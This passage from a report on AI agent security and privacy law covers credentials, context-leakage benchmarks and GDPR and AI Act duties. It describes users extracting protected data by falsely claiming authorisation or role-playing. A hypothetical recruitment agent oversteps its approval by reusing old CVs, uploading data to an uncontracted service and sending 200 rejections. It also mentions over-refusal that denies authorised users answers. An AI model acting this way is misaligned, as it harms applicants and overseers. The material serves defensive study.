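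Vendors have also counted leaked secrets directly, which avoids relying on people's memories and opinions. Radware's *The New .env* reports a search of files in which developers write standing instructions for their agents. In the six most affected file types, between 0.11% and 0.69% of files contained a confirmed or suspected credential. By contrast, about a quarter of the developers in 1Password's survey put credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. The two results are compatible because Radware's percentages are of files rather than developers, and one developer writes many files.

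OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises GitGuardian's larger count of nearly 29 million secrets exposed in 2025, up 34% in a year. That total includes leaks by people working without AI, but AI-assisted code changes leaked secrets at about twice the rate of human developers. The higher rate may partly reflect who uses coding assistants and for what kind of project, so the assistants may not have caused the whole difference.

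### The controls and what they cost

The first control is a separate identity for each agent, because the other controls depend on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that every agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and that the organisation keep a trusted registry and refuse access to any agent or key not listed in it. When the complaints agent opened a file, the retailer's log would then show the agent's identity instead of only an employee's name. A separate identity does not by itself reduce what the agent can read. The drawback is mostly delay, because an agent with its own account has no rights until someone grants them in each system, whereas one that borrows an employee's account can work at once.

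Least privilege means giving the agent only the rights its task requires. For the complaints agent, the retailer would first list the data needed to handle a complaint, perhaps the product, the purchase date and the delivery address. It would then replace general access to the database with a function that returns those fields for one order number. Finally, it would split the work between two agents, since the agencies suggest separate roles for reading and acting. One agent reads the email, fills in an order number and selects a type of fault from a fixed list. The other looks up the order and writes the reply, which the software can send only to the customer's registered address. The instruction to forward 50 records would not reach the second agent, because the first can pass on only the order number and the type of fault.

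This control reduces the agent's usefulness to the retailer more than any of the others. A customer's message about two orders and a flooded kitchen does not fit the form, so an employee has to take over. The agencies therefore advise starting with narrow access and widening it as the organisation learns how the agent behaves. An alternative is to have a person approve each step, but Docker notes that confirming every file read becomes tedious, which is why coding agents offer a setting that turns the confirmations off.

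People also work around access limits. In another case from NordLayer, a company's official connection kept an AI assistant out of internal documentation. An employee asked whether a new access token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. TechRadar advises offering approved routes to the data people need, in addition to restrictions.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a leaked credential can be used. When a task begins, a separate service checks the agent's identity and issues a credential for one system, valid for perhaps 15 minutes. The harness attaches it to the agent's requests, so the model never receives it. If the coding assistant had obtained its GitLab token this way, it would have had no reason to open the configuration file. The production passwords should still have been in a secure vault instead of that file.

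A long task can stop halfway when its credential expires. A network administrator in 1Password's survey described a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential. The administrator's company had almost no logs for non-human accounts, so finding the cause took a long time. Security Ledger reports that organisations also hesitate to cancel credentials they know have leaked because they fear such outages. Automatic renewal helps with long tasks, provided it stops when the task ends. Expiry does not recover data that the agent has already read and sent.

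An inventory records each agent's owner, purpose, systems, credentials and review date. The agencies advise checking it regularly against the agents actually running. A sensible place to start is internal automation tools and language model platforms, where respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey most often found agents they had not known about. The inventory doesn't limit what agents can do, but it takes staff time, and employees who must fill in a long form for every experiment may stop experimenting or stop reporting their experiments. For worker agents that exist for only a few minutes, it is probably enough to register the agent that starts them and cap the rights it can pass on.

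Only one in five organisations in the same survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents. An agent's accounts, keys and scheduled jobs can remain after it is switched off, so the owner should cancel every credential, remove the agent's permissions and connections to other software, decide what happens to any customer data in its memory, and then test that the old credentials no longer work. This can break a workflow that nobody knew depended on the agent. A cautious retailer would therefore suspend the complaints agent's access for two weeks before deleting anything, even though this keeps an unused account a little longer. The retailer should keep the logs after the deletion, since a customer may ask months later what the agent read.

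## Data exposed through what an agent says, remembers and passes on

Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials limit what an agent can read, but not what it does with the data it needs. An agent that arranges heavy deliveries may need to know that a customer cannot lift anything, and may still tell a supplier about her surgery. This is context leakage, as in the dishwasher case, and it can happen in the agent's answers, tool calls, messages to other agents, memory and logs.

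### Why an agent loses track of who may know what

Developers train language models mostly on conversations with one user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces agents' difficulty in keeping several users' information separate partly to the format of the training data. The format labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, with no label for a second user. When three people share an agent, the software usually puts all their messages under the "user" label, with a name in front of each. The model can read the names, but it has no built-in record of which facts belong to whom. Training also tends to reduce people's preferences to one score per reply, although a reply that suits one person may be improper for another to see.

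Reid and colleagues argue that data is also exposed because agents often pass information to each other as free text. The receiving agent cannot tell which details the sender included on purpose and which it should have removed.

An agent needs a rule for deciding what to remove. Most researchers in this area take theirs from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim et al., 2023) lists five elements that describe a flow: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for sale.

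Suppose a personal assistant agent has a record of its user's epilepsy diagnosis. It can properly share the diagnosis with her doctor, who needs it to treat her, but it should not share it with her employer unless she has asked it to. File permissions cannot distinguish these cases, because both messages draw on the same record.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that several users share, separates the question of whether a task needs a fact from the question of whether a given person may see it. To schedule a meeting, an agent needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not why. If the reason is a medical appointment, human resources may be allowed to know that, but the colleague who wants the meeting is not.

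Recent models can still disclose sensitive information that the recipient doesn't need. *AgentCIScope* (2026) describes an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that had to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent searched email and documents, found a sensitive background-check record and included it in the update, although the manager did not need it. This is a single demonstration, so it doesn't measure how often such leaks occur.

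Contextual integrity does not supply the norms themselves, and people disagree about them. People who checked the labels in Gupta and colleagues' benchmark agreed with 86.5% of the labels for what information suited the task and 80.6% of those for who could see it. A small difference between two models' leak rates may therefore mean little. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers have applied contextual integrity to language models inadequately.

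### Leaks in conversations with several people

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested whether models could leave a secret out of a meeting summary. In each of 20 synthetic transcripts, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the colleague must not find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins the meeting. The model must write a summary for all attendees, under an explicit instruction to preserve privacy.

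GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not lower these rates (40% for GPT-4 and 61% for ChatGPT). Over ten runs per transcript, GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once for 80% of transcripts.

In a related test, a character had to advise someone without betraying a friend's secret. In about half of the cases where ChatGPT revealed the secret, it had acknowledged in its reasoning that privacy mattered. In 38% of the cases, it had wrongly assumed that the listener already knew.

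These models date from 2023, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 wrote the small sample of transcripts, and the scoring counted only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrased secret.

Yang and colleagues ran longer exchanges with 26 models, several of them from 2026. In their privacy test, the model controls access to information such as a salary database, which an HR director may ask about but an engineer may not. Simulated users question it for up to ten rounds. In three of the four conditions, unauthorised users try to get around the rule by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 97 to 82 within five rounds and then levelled off. A single-question test would have missed most of this decline.

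A model can also get a high privacy score by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorised users, so the HR director would often have gone without an answer. GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights, scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helping authorised users, which suggests that developers can improve both at once.

When Yang and colleagues reran the same attacks on four models with the other users removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.6 points of privacy over the conversation instead of 20.2, but the other three models leaked more. GPT-5.2 went from no leaks to leaks in 32% of conversations, possibly because the legitimate users had kept the access rule in view. The leaks therefore cannot be attributed simply to the presence of several users, and a deployer has to test its own model in its own setting. Most of the unauthorised users in this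 study were trying to trick the model, so the scores do not measure how often an agent leaks to colleagues who ask in good faith.

*MuPPET* (2026) places an assistant with background knowledge about its user into a group conversation. The paper finds that one-to-one tests underestimate leakage in groups, and that existing defences only partly reduce this leakage and make the assistant less useful.

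When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the harness may summarise the earlier part. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* warns that the summary can silently drop safety instructions. For example, it could omit an instruction not to mention a customer's surgery but still include the surgery.

### Leaks behind a clean answer

In the dishwasher case, a check of the agent's final message to the customer would miss the exposure, because the medical note went to the supplier.

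*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks channel by channel. Its 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each typically has 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needs only three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked through the scenarios both as a single agent and as a pair in which a coordinator delegates to a worker, which gave 4,979 usable runs. A channel counted as leaking if it contained any sensitive field the task did not need. The table shows the results for the pair, except that the figures for tool calls and logs come from a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model.

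| Channel | How the medical note could leak | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The agent mentions the surgery in a confirmation that it copies to the supplier | 27.2% |
| Messages to other agents | The repair agent forwards the whole file to a delivery agent | 68.8% |
| Memory | The agent stores the note where a marketing agent can read it | 46.7% |
| Calls to tools | The agent pastes the file into a courier's online quote form | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
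| Logs | The harness records the agent's reasoning about the surgery | Higher than for tool calls (85% against 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Logs expose more sensitive data than tool calls do because an agent may reason about a sensitive fact and decide not to send it, yet the log still records the reasoning.

Splitting the work between two agents reduced the share of final answers that leaked from 43.2% with a single agent to 27.2%. But 68.9% of the two-agent runs leaked somewhere in the answer, messages or memory, and 41.7% leaked only in the messages or memory. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that a check of final answers would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Such a check would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked, so the case against checking only the answer is stronger than their figure suggests.

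Messages leaked data about as often without an attack (69.3% of runs) as with the strongest attacks (66.3%). In a separate test without attacks, a filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, but the rate in internal channels stayed at 31% because the filter did not check them. An instruction to respect privacy reduced leaks to 19% in final answers and only to 29% in internal channels.

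The exact rates will not carry over to other deployments. The models are from 2024, and a smaller test of four common agent frameworks, also without attacks, found leaks in only 28% to 35% of runs' messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues also define a leak strictly, as any unnecessary field that one agent passes to another, and acknowledge that this is not always a breach. If the repair agent tells the retailer's own delivery agent about the surgery, no outsider has learned of it, but the risk increases because the delivery agent can now repeat it to a courier.

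Agents that remember earlier tasks can leak information from them in later ones. Gupta and colleagues built 265 workplace scenarios in which a team shares a system of agents and every task can be completed without revealing anything improper. They compared systems without memory to those with private, shared or mixed memory. With memory, agents were better at leaving out facts that the task did not need, but more information reached users who should not have seen it. Agents also passed on improper information more often when it looked relevant to the task than when it was clearly unrelated. For example, a customer's surgery is at risk of being passed on because it seems relevant to a delivery.

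An agent can reveal something that nobody told it. It might record in one session that a customer cannot lift anything, and in another that she is at the hospital every Tuesday, which together suggest a course of treatment. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such latent privacy risks across sessions. The same can happen across agents. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) describes earlier research in which an adversary combined harmless answers from several agents to work out private facts that none of them had stated. Prompting the agents to reason step by step blocked only 31% to 39% of these reconstructions.

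Researchers know less about what causes agents to leak data when they talk to each other. *Loose Lips* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks did not separate the effects of the dialogue, the model and the agent's role, and introduces one that varies the prompt, the model family and the number of turns.

### Three controls applied to one customer record

Suppose the new seal does not stop the leak and the retailer replaces the whole dishwasher. The customer's record holds her name, address, payment history and the note about her surgery. The courier needs her name, her address and the instruction to bring the machine indoors. Her landlord, who wants to be present for the delivery, needs only the date.

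**A separate context for each party** stops leaks from one party's conversation into another's, including the gradual leaks that Yang and colleagues measured. The context is the text that the model works from. The retailer's software opens one context for the courier, containing the name, the address and the words "carry indoors", and another for the landlord, containing only the date. Even if the landlord asks repeatedly why the tenant needs help, the model has no information about this to reveal.

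The separation fails if both contexts draw on a shared memory or if the software copies the whole record into each of them. Separating the contexts also makes coordination harder. If the landlord is free only after four o'clock, somebody has to write a rule that lets this fact pass to the courier's context. Gupta and colleagues found a similar drawback when they divided data between agents. Violations fell significantly, but largely because the agents shared less information overall, and the agents completed fewer tasks correctly.

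**Placeholders** let the agent work without the real values. Before the record reaches the model, trusted software replaces the address with the label DELIVERY_ADDRESS and the note with HEALTH_NOTE. The agent writes to the courier using these labels. The software then checks which fields a courier may receive and fills in the address but not the note. The agent's memory, its messages to other agents, its reasoning log and the text sent to the model's provider contain only labels. If the software logs the finished messages, though, those logs contain the real values.

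Free text is the main gap. If the customer writes in an email that she has just left hospital, the software must recognise this as health information before it can replace it. That is difficult because 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified were rewordings, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnosis code, rather than exact copies or standard identifiers. The label HEALTH_NOTE also reveals that a health note exists. The agent cannot read the note, so the software has to provide a separate yes-or-no field for whether the dishwasher must go indoors.

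El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a related control that masks unneeded fields in messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. A retailer might well accept that trade-off. In 50 other scenarios, the researchers barred agents from sharing any sensitive data, and completion fell to between 35% and 65%.

**A script written without the data.** A planning agent receives the task and the names of the available fields and functions, but not the record. It writes a short script that fetches the record, requests indoor delivery if the customer cannot lift, sends the name and address to the courier, and sends the date to the landlord. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the script on the real data. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the interpreter tracks where each piece of data came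 from and blocks any flow to an unauthorised destination. If the script tried to send the courier the whole record, the interpreter would stop it at that line.

The planning agent cannot leak the customer's data, because it never receives the data. Instructions hidden in the record cannot change the plan either, since the agent wrote the plan before the record was read. But the script's actions can still reveal information. It requests indoor delivery only for customers who cannot lift, so a courier who knows this learns something about the customer's health. The interpreter could block the request, but then the dishwasher would not be carried inside. Free text, such as the customer's complaint, still has to be read by a model, and that model can leak it. The interpreter's error messages and logs may also contain the customer's data.

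These controls all depend on the retailer's rules about who may receive which data. If they wrongly allow couriers to receive health notes, the software will fill in the note and the interpreter will let it through.

The retailer can look for the remaining leaks by creating a fictitious customer, running test conversations as long as its real ones, and searching every channel for her details. Because agents paraphrase, it needs a model to judge the text as well as a search for exact words. A detector by El Yagoubi and colleagues that combines both caught about 93% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages. On 10,000 live messages containing 100 leaks, it would catch about 93 and raise about 475 false alarms, so five out of six alerts would be wrong. Staff could manage this in a test, but reviewing every alert in live use would soon exhaust them.

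The retailer needs logs to trace an exposure, but a full log is another copy of the customer's data. A sensible compromise is to record the name of each field the agent sends, its recipient and the time, but not the value. The log would then show that the agent sent a health note to the supplier on a given day without repeating the note's contents. It would miss data paraphrased in free text, so the retailer may still want to keep full messages for a few weeks and give only a few people access.

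## How data protection law and AI law apply to an agent's actions

If the retailer's log shows that its agent sent a health note to a supplier, the retailer has a legal problem as well as a technical one. Organisations usually approve an agent once, based on a description of its task. But the agent chooses its own steps each time it runs, and any of them can trigger a legal duty that nobody considered at approval.

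The two EU laws that matter most here are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. The GDPR covers almost any use of personal data by an organisation. It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and some on processors, which handle data on the controller's behalf. A deployer that runs an agent on its customers' or applicants' data is normally a controller. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), treats an agent as one of the means a controller chooses, so the controller stays responsible for what the agent does.

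### A recruitment agent that goes beyond its approval

Suppose a Spanish logistics company receives 300 applications for a transport planner job. It has approved an agent to read them, score them against the job requirements and propose a shortlist to a recruiter. The agent can also search company files, use online services and send email.

The agent finds few strong candidates, so it searches the files and adds 90 people who applied for driving jobs last year. They sent their CVs for a different vacancy. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may generally use it for another only if the two are compatible, the person consents or a law allows it. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, what people would expect and how the new use could affect them. The search may well be lawful if the company told last year's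 applicants that it would keep their CVs for future vacancies, but very probably is not if it promised to delete them. The AEPD notes that a controller must inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose, which is impossible if the agent searches first and reports afterwards.

Approving the agent for "human resources" in general would not solve this. The new risks of agents listed by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, include setting overly broad purposes to allow for open-ended tasks.

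One application is in Polish, and the agent uploads it to a translation service it found online. Under the AEPD's analysis, a service that receives personal data to carry out part of the controller's task acts as a processor. The GDPR requires the controller to have a contract with specific terms with each processor, and the company has none with this service. If the service also trains its own models on uploaded text, it is using the CV for a separate purpose, which needs its own legal basis. Looking up average salaries on a website would raise neither problem, as long as the site receives no personal data and cannot link the request to anyone.

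The translation service's servers are outside the EU, so the upload is also an international transfer. The GDPR allows transfers to countries whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. For other countries it usually requires safeguards, such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. A web address does not reliably show where a server is, so someone reading the agent's log may not be able to tell that an upload was an international transfer.

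The agent then emails rejections to the 200 lowest-scoring applicants. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Recruitment without human intervention is one of the regulation's examples. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The company had approved the agent only to make proposals to a recruiter, so it had probably checked none of these conditions.

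Having a recruiter review an agent's ranking of candidates does not necessarily take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An agent's ranking could also count if the recruiter draws strongly on it. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* uses evidence from more than 30 employers and finds that many are likely making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not reliably show how common the problem is. According to *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, most of these employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. Human involvement counts only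 if the reviewer can genuinely influence the outcome before it takes effect and has the authority and competence to change it. A recruiter who approves 200 rejections in ten minutes, spending three seconds on each, may not meet that test.

The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. AEPD does not think every agent needs one, but the regulation lists automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about people as a case that does. The company's assessment covered an agent that reads new applications and proposes a shortlist. It did not cover old CVs, a foreign translation service or automatic rejections, so the company has to revise it.

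None of these duties is specific to agents. An employee who uploaded the Polish CV would have created the same duties, and AEPD notes that replacing a travel administrator with an agent that queries the same services may leave the processing unchanged. But the employee might have asked first, and would not have uploaded 300 CVs overnight.

### The 72-hour breach notice

On Friday at 5 p.m., the agent emails the shortlist, with a note about one candidate's disability, to a supplier's employee who shares the hiring manager's name. This is a personal data breach, which the GDPR defines as a failure of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The agent's search of last year's CVs may have been unlawful, but it was not a breach in this sense if the data stayed with people entitled to see it.

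The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. If the supplier reports the email on Monday at 9 a.m., the company has until Thursday at 9 a.m. to notify the regulator, and it can add details later.

An automatic monitor might have raised an alert at 5:05 p.m. on Friday, but the regulation does not specify whether an unread alert counts as awareness. Under European regulators' guidance, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. The regulators also expect prompt investigation, so a company that ignored the alert all weekend would have difficulty defending the delay. A processor must report breaches to its controller without undue delay, but the translation service may not know that the logistics company is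 its customer.

Other laws can impose further deadlines. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare agent that exposes patient data through a compromised connection. Besides the GDPR notice, the EU's cybersecurity directive NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, and a financial firm would have to follow a third set of rules. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for these reports. As of August 2026, its proposed changes to the GDPR and NIS2 were still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

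### What regulators have said about agents

Data protection authorities have mostly applied existing law to agents. *Approaches of Turkish and international authorities to agentic AI*, by the law firm Egemenoglu, compares texts from the ICO (January 2026), AEPD (February 2026), Turkey's authority (March 2026) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (November 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. Nannini and colleagues report that the Dutch authority agreed in a warning in February 2026. In November the Global Privacy Assembly, the authorities' international body, adopted a resolution on agents. According to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*, the resolution restates data protection duties and the importance of human oversight.

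AEPD's guidance, which is more practical than most, adopts a rule of thumb against the combination of permissions that made the retailer's complaints agent unsafe. It applies the rule to any unsupervised action, including actions that don't send data out. The recruitment agent breaks the rule because the CVs it reads are written by strangers. AEPD presents the rule as a minimum, because an agent could follow it and still collect too much data or use outdated records.

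Regulators have had little direct experience of agents so far. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many of the large technology companies, dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. It had discussed agent launches with five companies, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. The only common theme the DPC could identify was a continuing lack of clarity about how the agents work, process personal data and affect users' rights. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) writes for the ICO that organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance on an ongoing basis, so a single approval at launch would not be enough.

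### How use makes an agent high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act does not define "agent". As Nannini and colleagues explain, an agent's classification depends on what it is used for, not how it is built. An agent that summarises meetings is subject only to transparency duties. The same model with the same tools is high-risk if it screens CVs, because Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Narrow procedural tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format, are exempt, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which includes those that rank candidates.

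The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment systems, the provider normally performs this check itself. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and inform candidates.

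A deployer can become a provider without building anything. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Suppose the logistics company had bought a general office assistant that its provider intended for drafting and summarising, and a recruiter asked it to rank applicants. The company would then have to complete a conformity assessment without having seen how the product works internally.

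It is less clear when the original provider is also responsible. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse. Nannini and colleagues advise those that sell general-purpose agents either to exclude high-risk uses in both the contract and the software, or to design for them. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classification. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidelines that were available by July.

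The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, monitor and interrupt them, in proportion to the risk. A weekly log review may be enough for an agent that sorts applications into folders, but it is too late for one that sends rejections, because candidates may already have accepted other jobs. Nannini and colleagues argue that irreversible actions may need approval in advance, and that this limit has to be enforced outside the model because the model may not follow an instruction in a prompt. They also cite a legal analysis in which Fink warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures that no one in that position could have prevented.

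AI law has its own reporting rules for serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An agent that systematically rejected older applicants could therefore cause a serious incident. The provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A deployer that discovers one must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The company needs to assess each event under both AI law and data protection law, because some events may be reportable under only one, such as a discriminatory ranking (AI law) or a misdirected email (data protection law).

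### The dates now in force

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the rules for high-risk systems shortly before most of them were due to apply. It was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The table sets the original timetable beside the new dates, which come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

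| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, which the amendments did not postpone |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions, and the marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including recruitment |
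| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The logistics company therefore has about a year before the high-risk duties apply to its agent. A system already on the market by then may be exempt until its design changes significantly, under a grace period that the Omnibus clarified. The GDPR already applies in full, as does the ban on inferring emotions from people's faces or voices at work, which the Commission's guidelines extend to job candidates. If the agent chose a video-interview tool that scored candidates' enthusiasm, the company could face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

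### Drift outside what was assessed

A conformity assessment examines a system at one point in time. The Act requires a new one after a "substantial modification", roughly a change the provider did not plan for that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent can undergo such a change without anyone modifying it.

Choosing a tool from a documented list is not a substantial modification, provided the original assessment covered the list. Retraining the model on a company's hiring decisions could be one. Gradual change through use is harder to classify. Over six months, the recruitment agent might store hundreds of recruiters' comments in its memory and begin to favour candidates from two employers. Its model and instructions would be the same, and no single day's change would look like a modification.

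Providers can't feasibly test everything in advance either. An agent that can use any of *k* tools at each of *n* steps has *kⁿ* possible sequences, so eight tools and six steps give 262,144. Nannini and colleagues conclude from this, and from the lack of good monitoring, that providers cannot lawfully place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. If a provider can't tell whether an agent still behaves as it did when assessed, the provider can't show that the agent meets the requirements on accuracy, logging and oversight.

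The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion is narrower than it seems. The paper described the requirements as already binding in April 2026, although the high-risk duties did not apply then and will not apply to recruitment until December 2027. The conclusion is also limited to "untraceable" drift. A provider can trace much of the drift by following the paper's own remedy, which is to save versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the original tests and reassess it when the difference passes a threshold. The provider can also reduce the number of possible action sequences by limiting the agent's tools. With three tools instead of eight, an agent has only 729 six-step sequences.

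Existing duties arguably already deal with drift. The GDPR has no one-off product approval, and its duties apply to whatever the controller is currently doing with the data. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) describes the Irish regulator's view that companies should keep impact assessments up to date and are responsible for monitoring AI systems after launch. Min argues in *The ADM moment* that privacy law will govern agents more than laws written for AI will.

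For the recruitment agent, this view is largely right. The GDPR already requires the company to notice and correct unfair use of applicants' data, however the change is classified under the AI Act. But this duty does not give the company a method for monitoring the agent. The GDPR also covers only personal data, so it might not apply to an agent whose behaviour drifted while it was controlling a power station's pumps.

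### Systems of several agents

Nannini and colleagues also point out that no EU instrument requires a risk taxonomy for systems made up of several AI components. The AI Act's recitals call for a taxonomy for the most powerful general-purpose models, but not for combinations of agents from different providers. Nannini and colleagues want a taxonomy that covers errors that spread between agents, harm that emerges when individually safe agents are combined, unclear responsibility, and small changes that accumulate over time.

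Suppose the recruitment agent treats an interview invitation as declined after 48 hours without an answer, and some candidates use personal assistant agents that hold back non-urgent messages while their users are in hospital. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they remove sick people from the shortlist. Someone assessing either agent alone could easily miss this.

Under existing law, the employer is responsible for discriminatory hiring, and it could discover the pattern by checking who drops out and why. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant. However, Nannini and colleagues note that the Act gives providers no way to compel cooperation from the operator of a tool the agent selected while running, because they have no prior contract with that operator.

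Voluntary taxonomies, including Singapore's framework and the Eticas taxonomy, already prompt the employer to ask about interactions between agents. A compulsory taxonomy would do the same, but it would not tell the employer how the candidates' assistants handle messages. The larger gap is that nobody has a duty to assess the agents together or to share the information needed to do so. The claim that existing duties suffice is therefore weak on this point, but a compulsory taxonomy would fix only a small part of the problem.

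### The same rejection under four sets of rules

The 200 automatic rejections would have different legal consequences elsewhere. In the UK, the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) explains, organisations have been able to use automated decisions more freely since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards and a right to challenge the decisions. In California, regulations on automated decisions take effect for businesses on 1 January 2027. Min summarises the main duties they impose.

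| Place | Rule on automatic rejection | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Restricted to three exceptions, with safeguards such as human review | Binding now, with AI Act duties to follow in December 2027 |
| UK | Generally allowed, with safeguards and a right to challenge | Binding now |
| California | Allowed with notice before use, an opt-out or human appeal, and an explanation | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
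| Singapore | No specific ban in the agent framework, which recommends human accountability | Voluntary, alongside binding data protection law |

EU law restricts automated rejections unless the employer can find an exception, while California allows them and leaves it to the applicant to opt out or appeal. The difference is smaller when an agent begins rejecting people without approval, because California requires notice before the system is used. An employer that learns about the rejections from its log has therefore failed to comply with both California's notice requirement and Article 22 of the GDPR.

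Singapore's framework has no penalties of its own, so a company can ignore it without consequence unless something else goes wrong. But Singapore can revise it quickly, whereas the EU took eight months to agree on amendments that, for high-risk systems, mainly delayed the rules. A company that operates in all four places should probably adopt the EU's rule on decisions and use Singapore's more specific advice to apply it.

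### Which checks software can perform

Software is good at establishing facts about an agent's action, and much less good at deciding what they mean in law.

| Issue | Software can establish | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose | The agent opened files outside the approved set | Whether the new use is compatible with the old one |
| New processor | The recipient is not on the list of contracted services | What role the recipient has and whether its terms are adequate |
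| Transfer | The service's declared hosting countries are not all approved | Whether safeguards will work in that country |
| Automated decision | No named person approved the rejection | Whether the reviewer had any real influence |
| Breach | Which data went to whom, and when the notice is due | Whether anyone is at risk |
| Drift | The agent's results have moved away from its original tests | Whether the change is a substantial modification |

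The software has to run these checks before the agent acts. Nannini and colleagues suggest listing every tool an agent can use and checking whether each one processes personal data, connects to certain products, publishes on a platform or operates in a regulated sector. The company can then block any tool or recipient not on the list and send the request to a person. The software holds only the steps that depend on the blocked one, so the agent could keep scoring the Spanish applications while someone considers the Polish CV.

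Measuring drift does not settle the legal question. Suppose the agent shortlisted 30% of applicants in its original tests and now shortlists 22% of 300. Chance alone would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time, so the software should raise an alert. With only 30 applicants, a similar gap could easily arise by chance. Even the larger sample can't show whether the agent has changed or this month's applicants were weaker, so a person has to look at the applications.

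Automation can also reduce the paperwork. AEPD suggests using agents to check many suppliers' contracts and terms of service as they change. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national authorities, plans to publish templates for breach notices and impact assessments, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Software could use the log to fill in much of a breach template, including the time, the recipient and the number of people affected.

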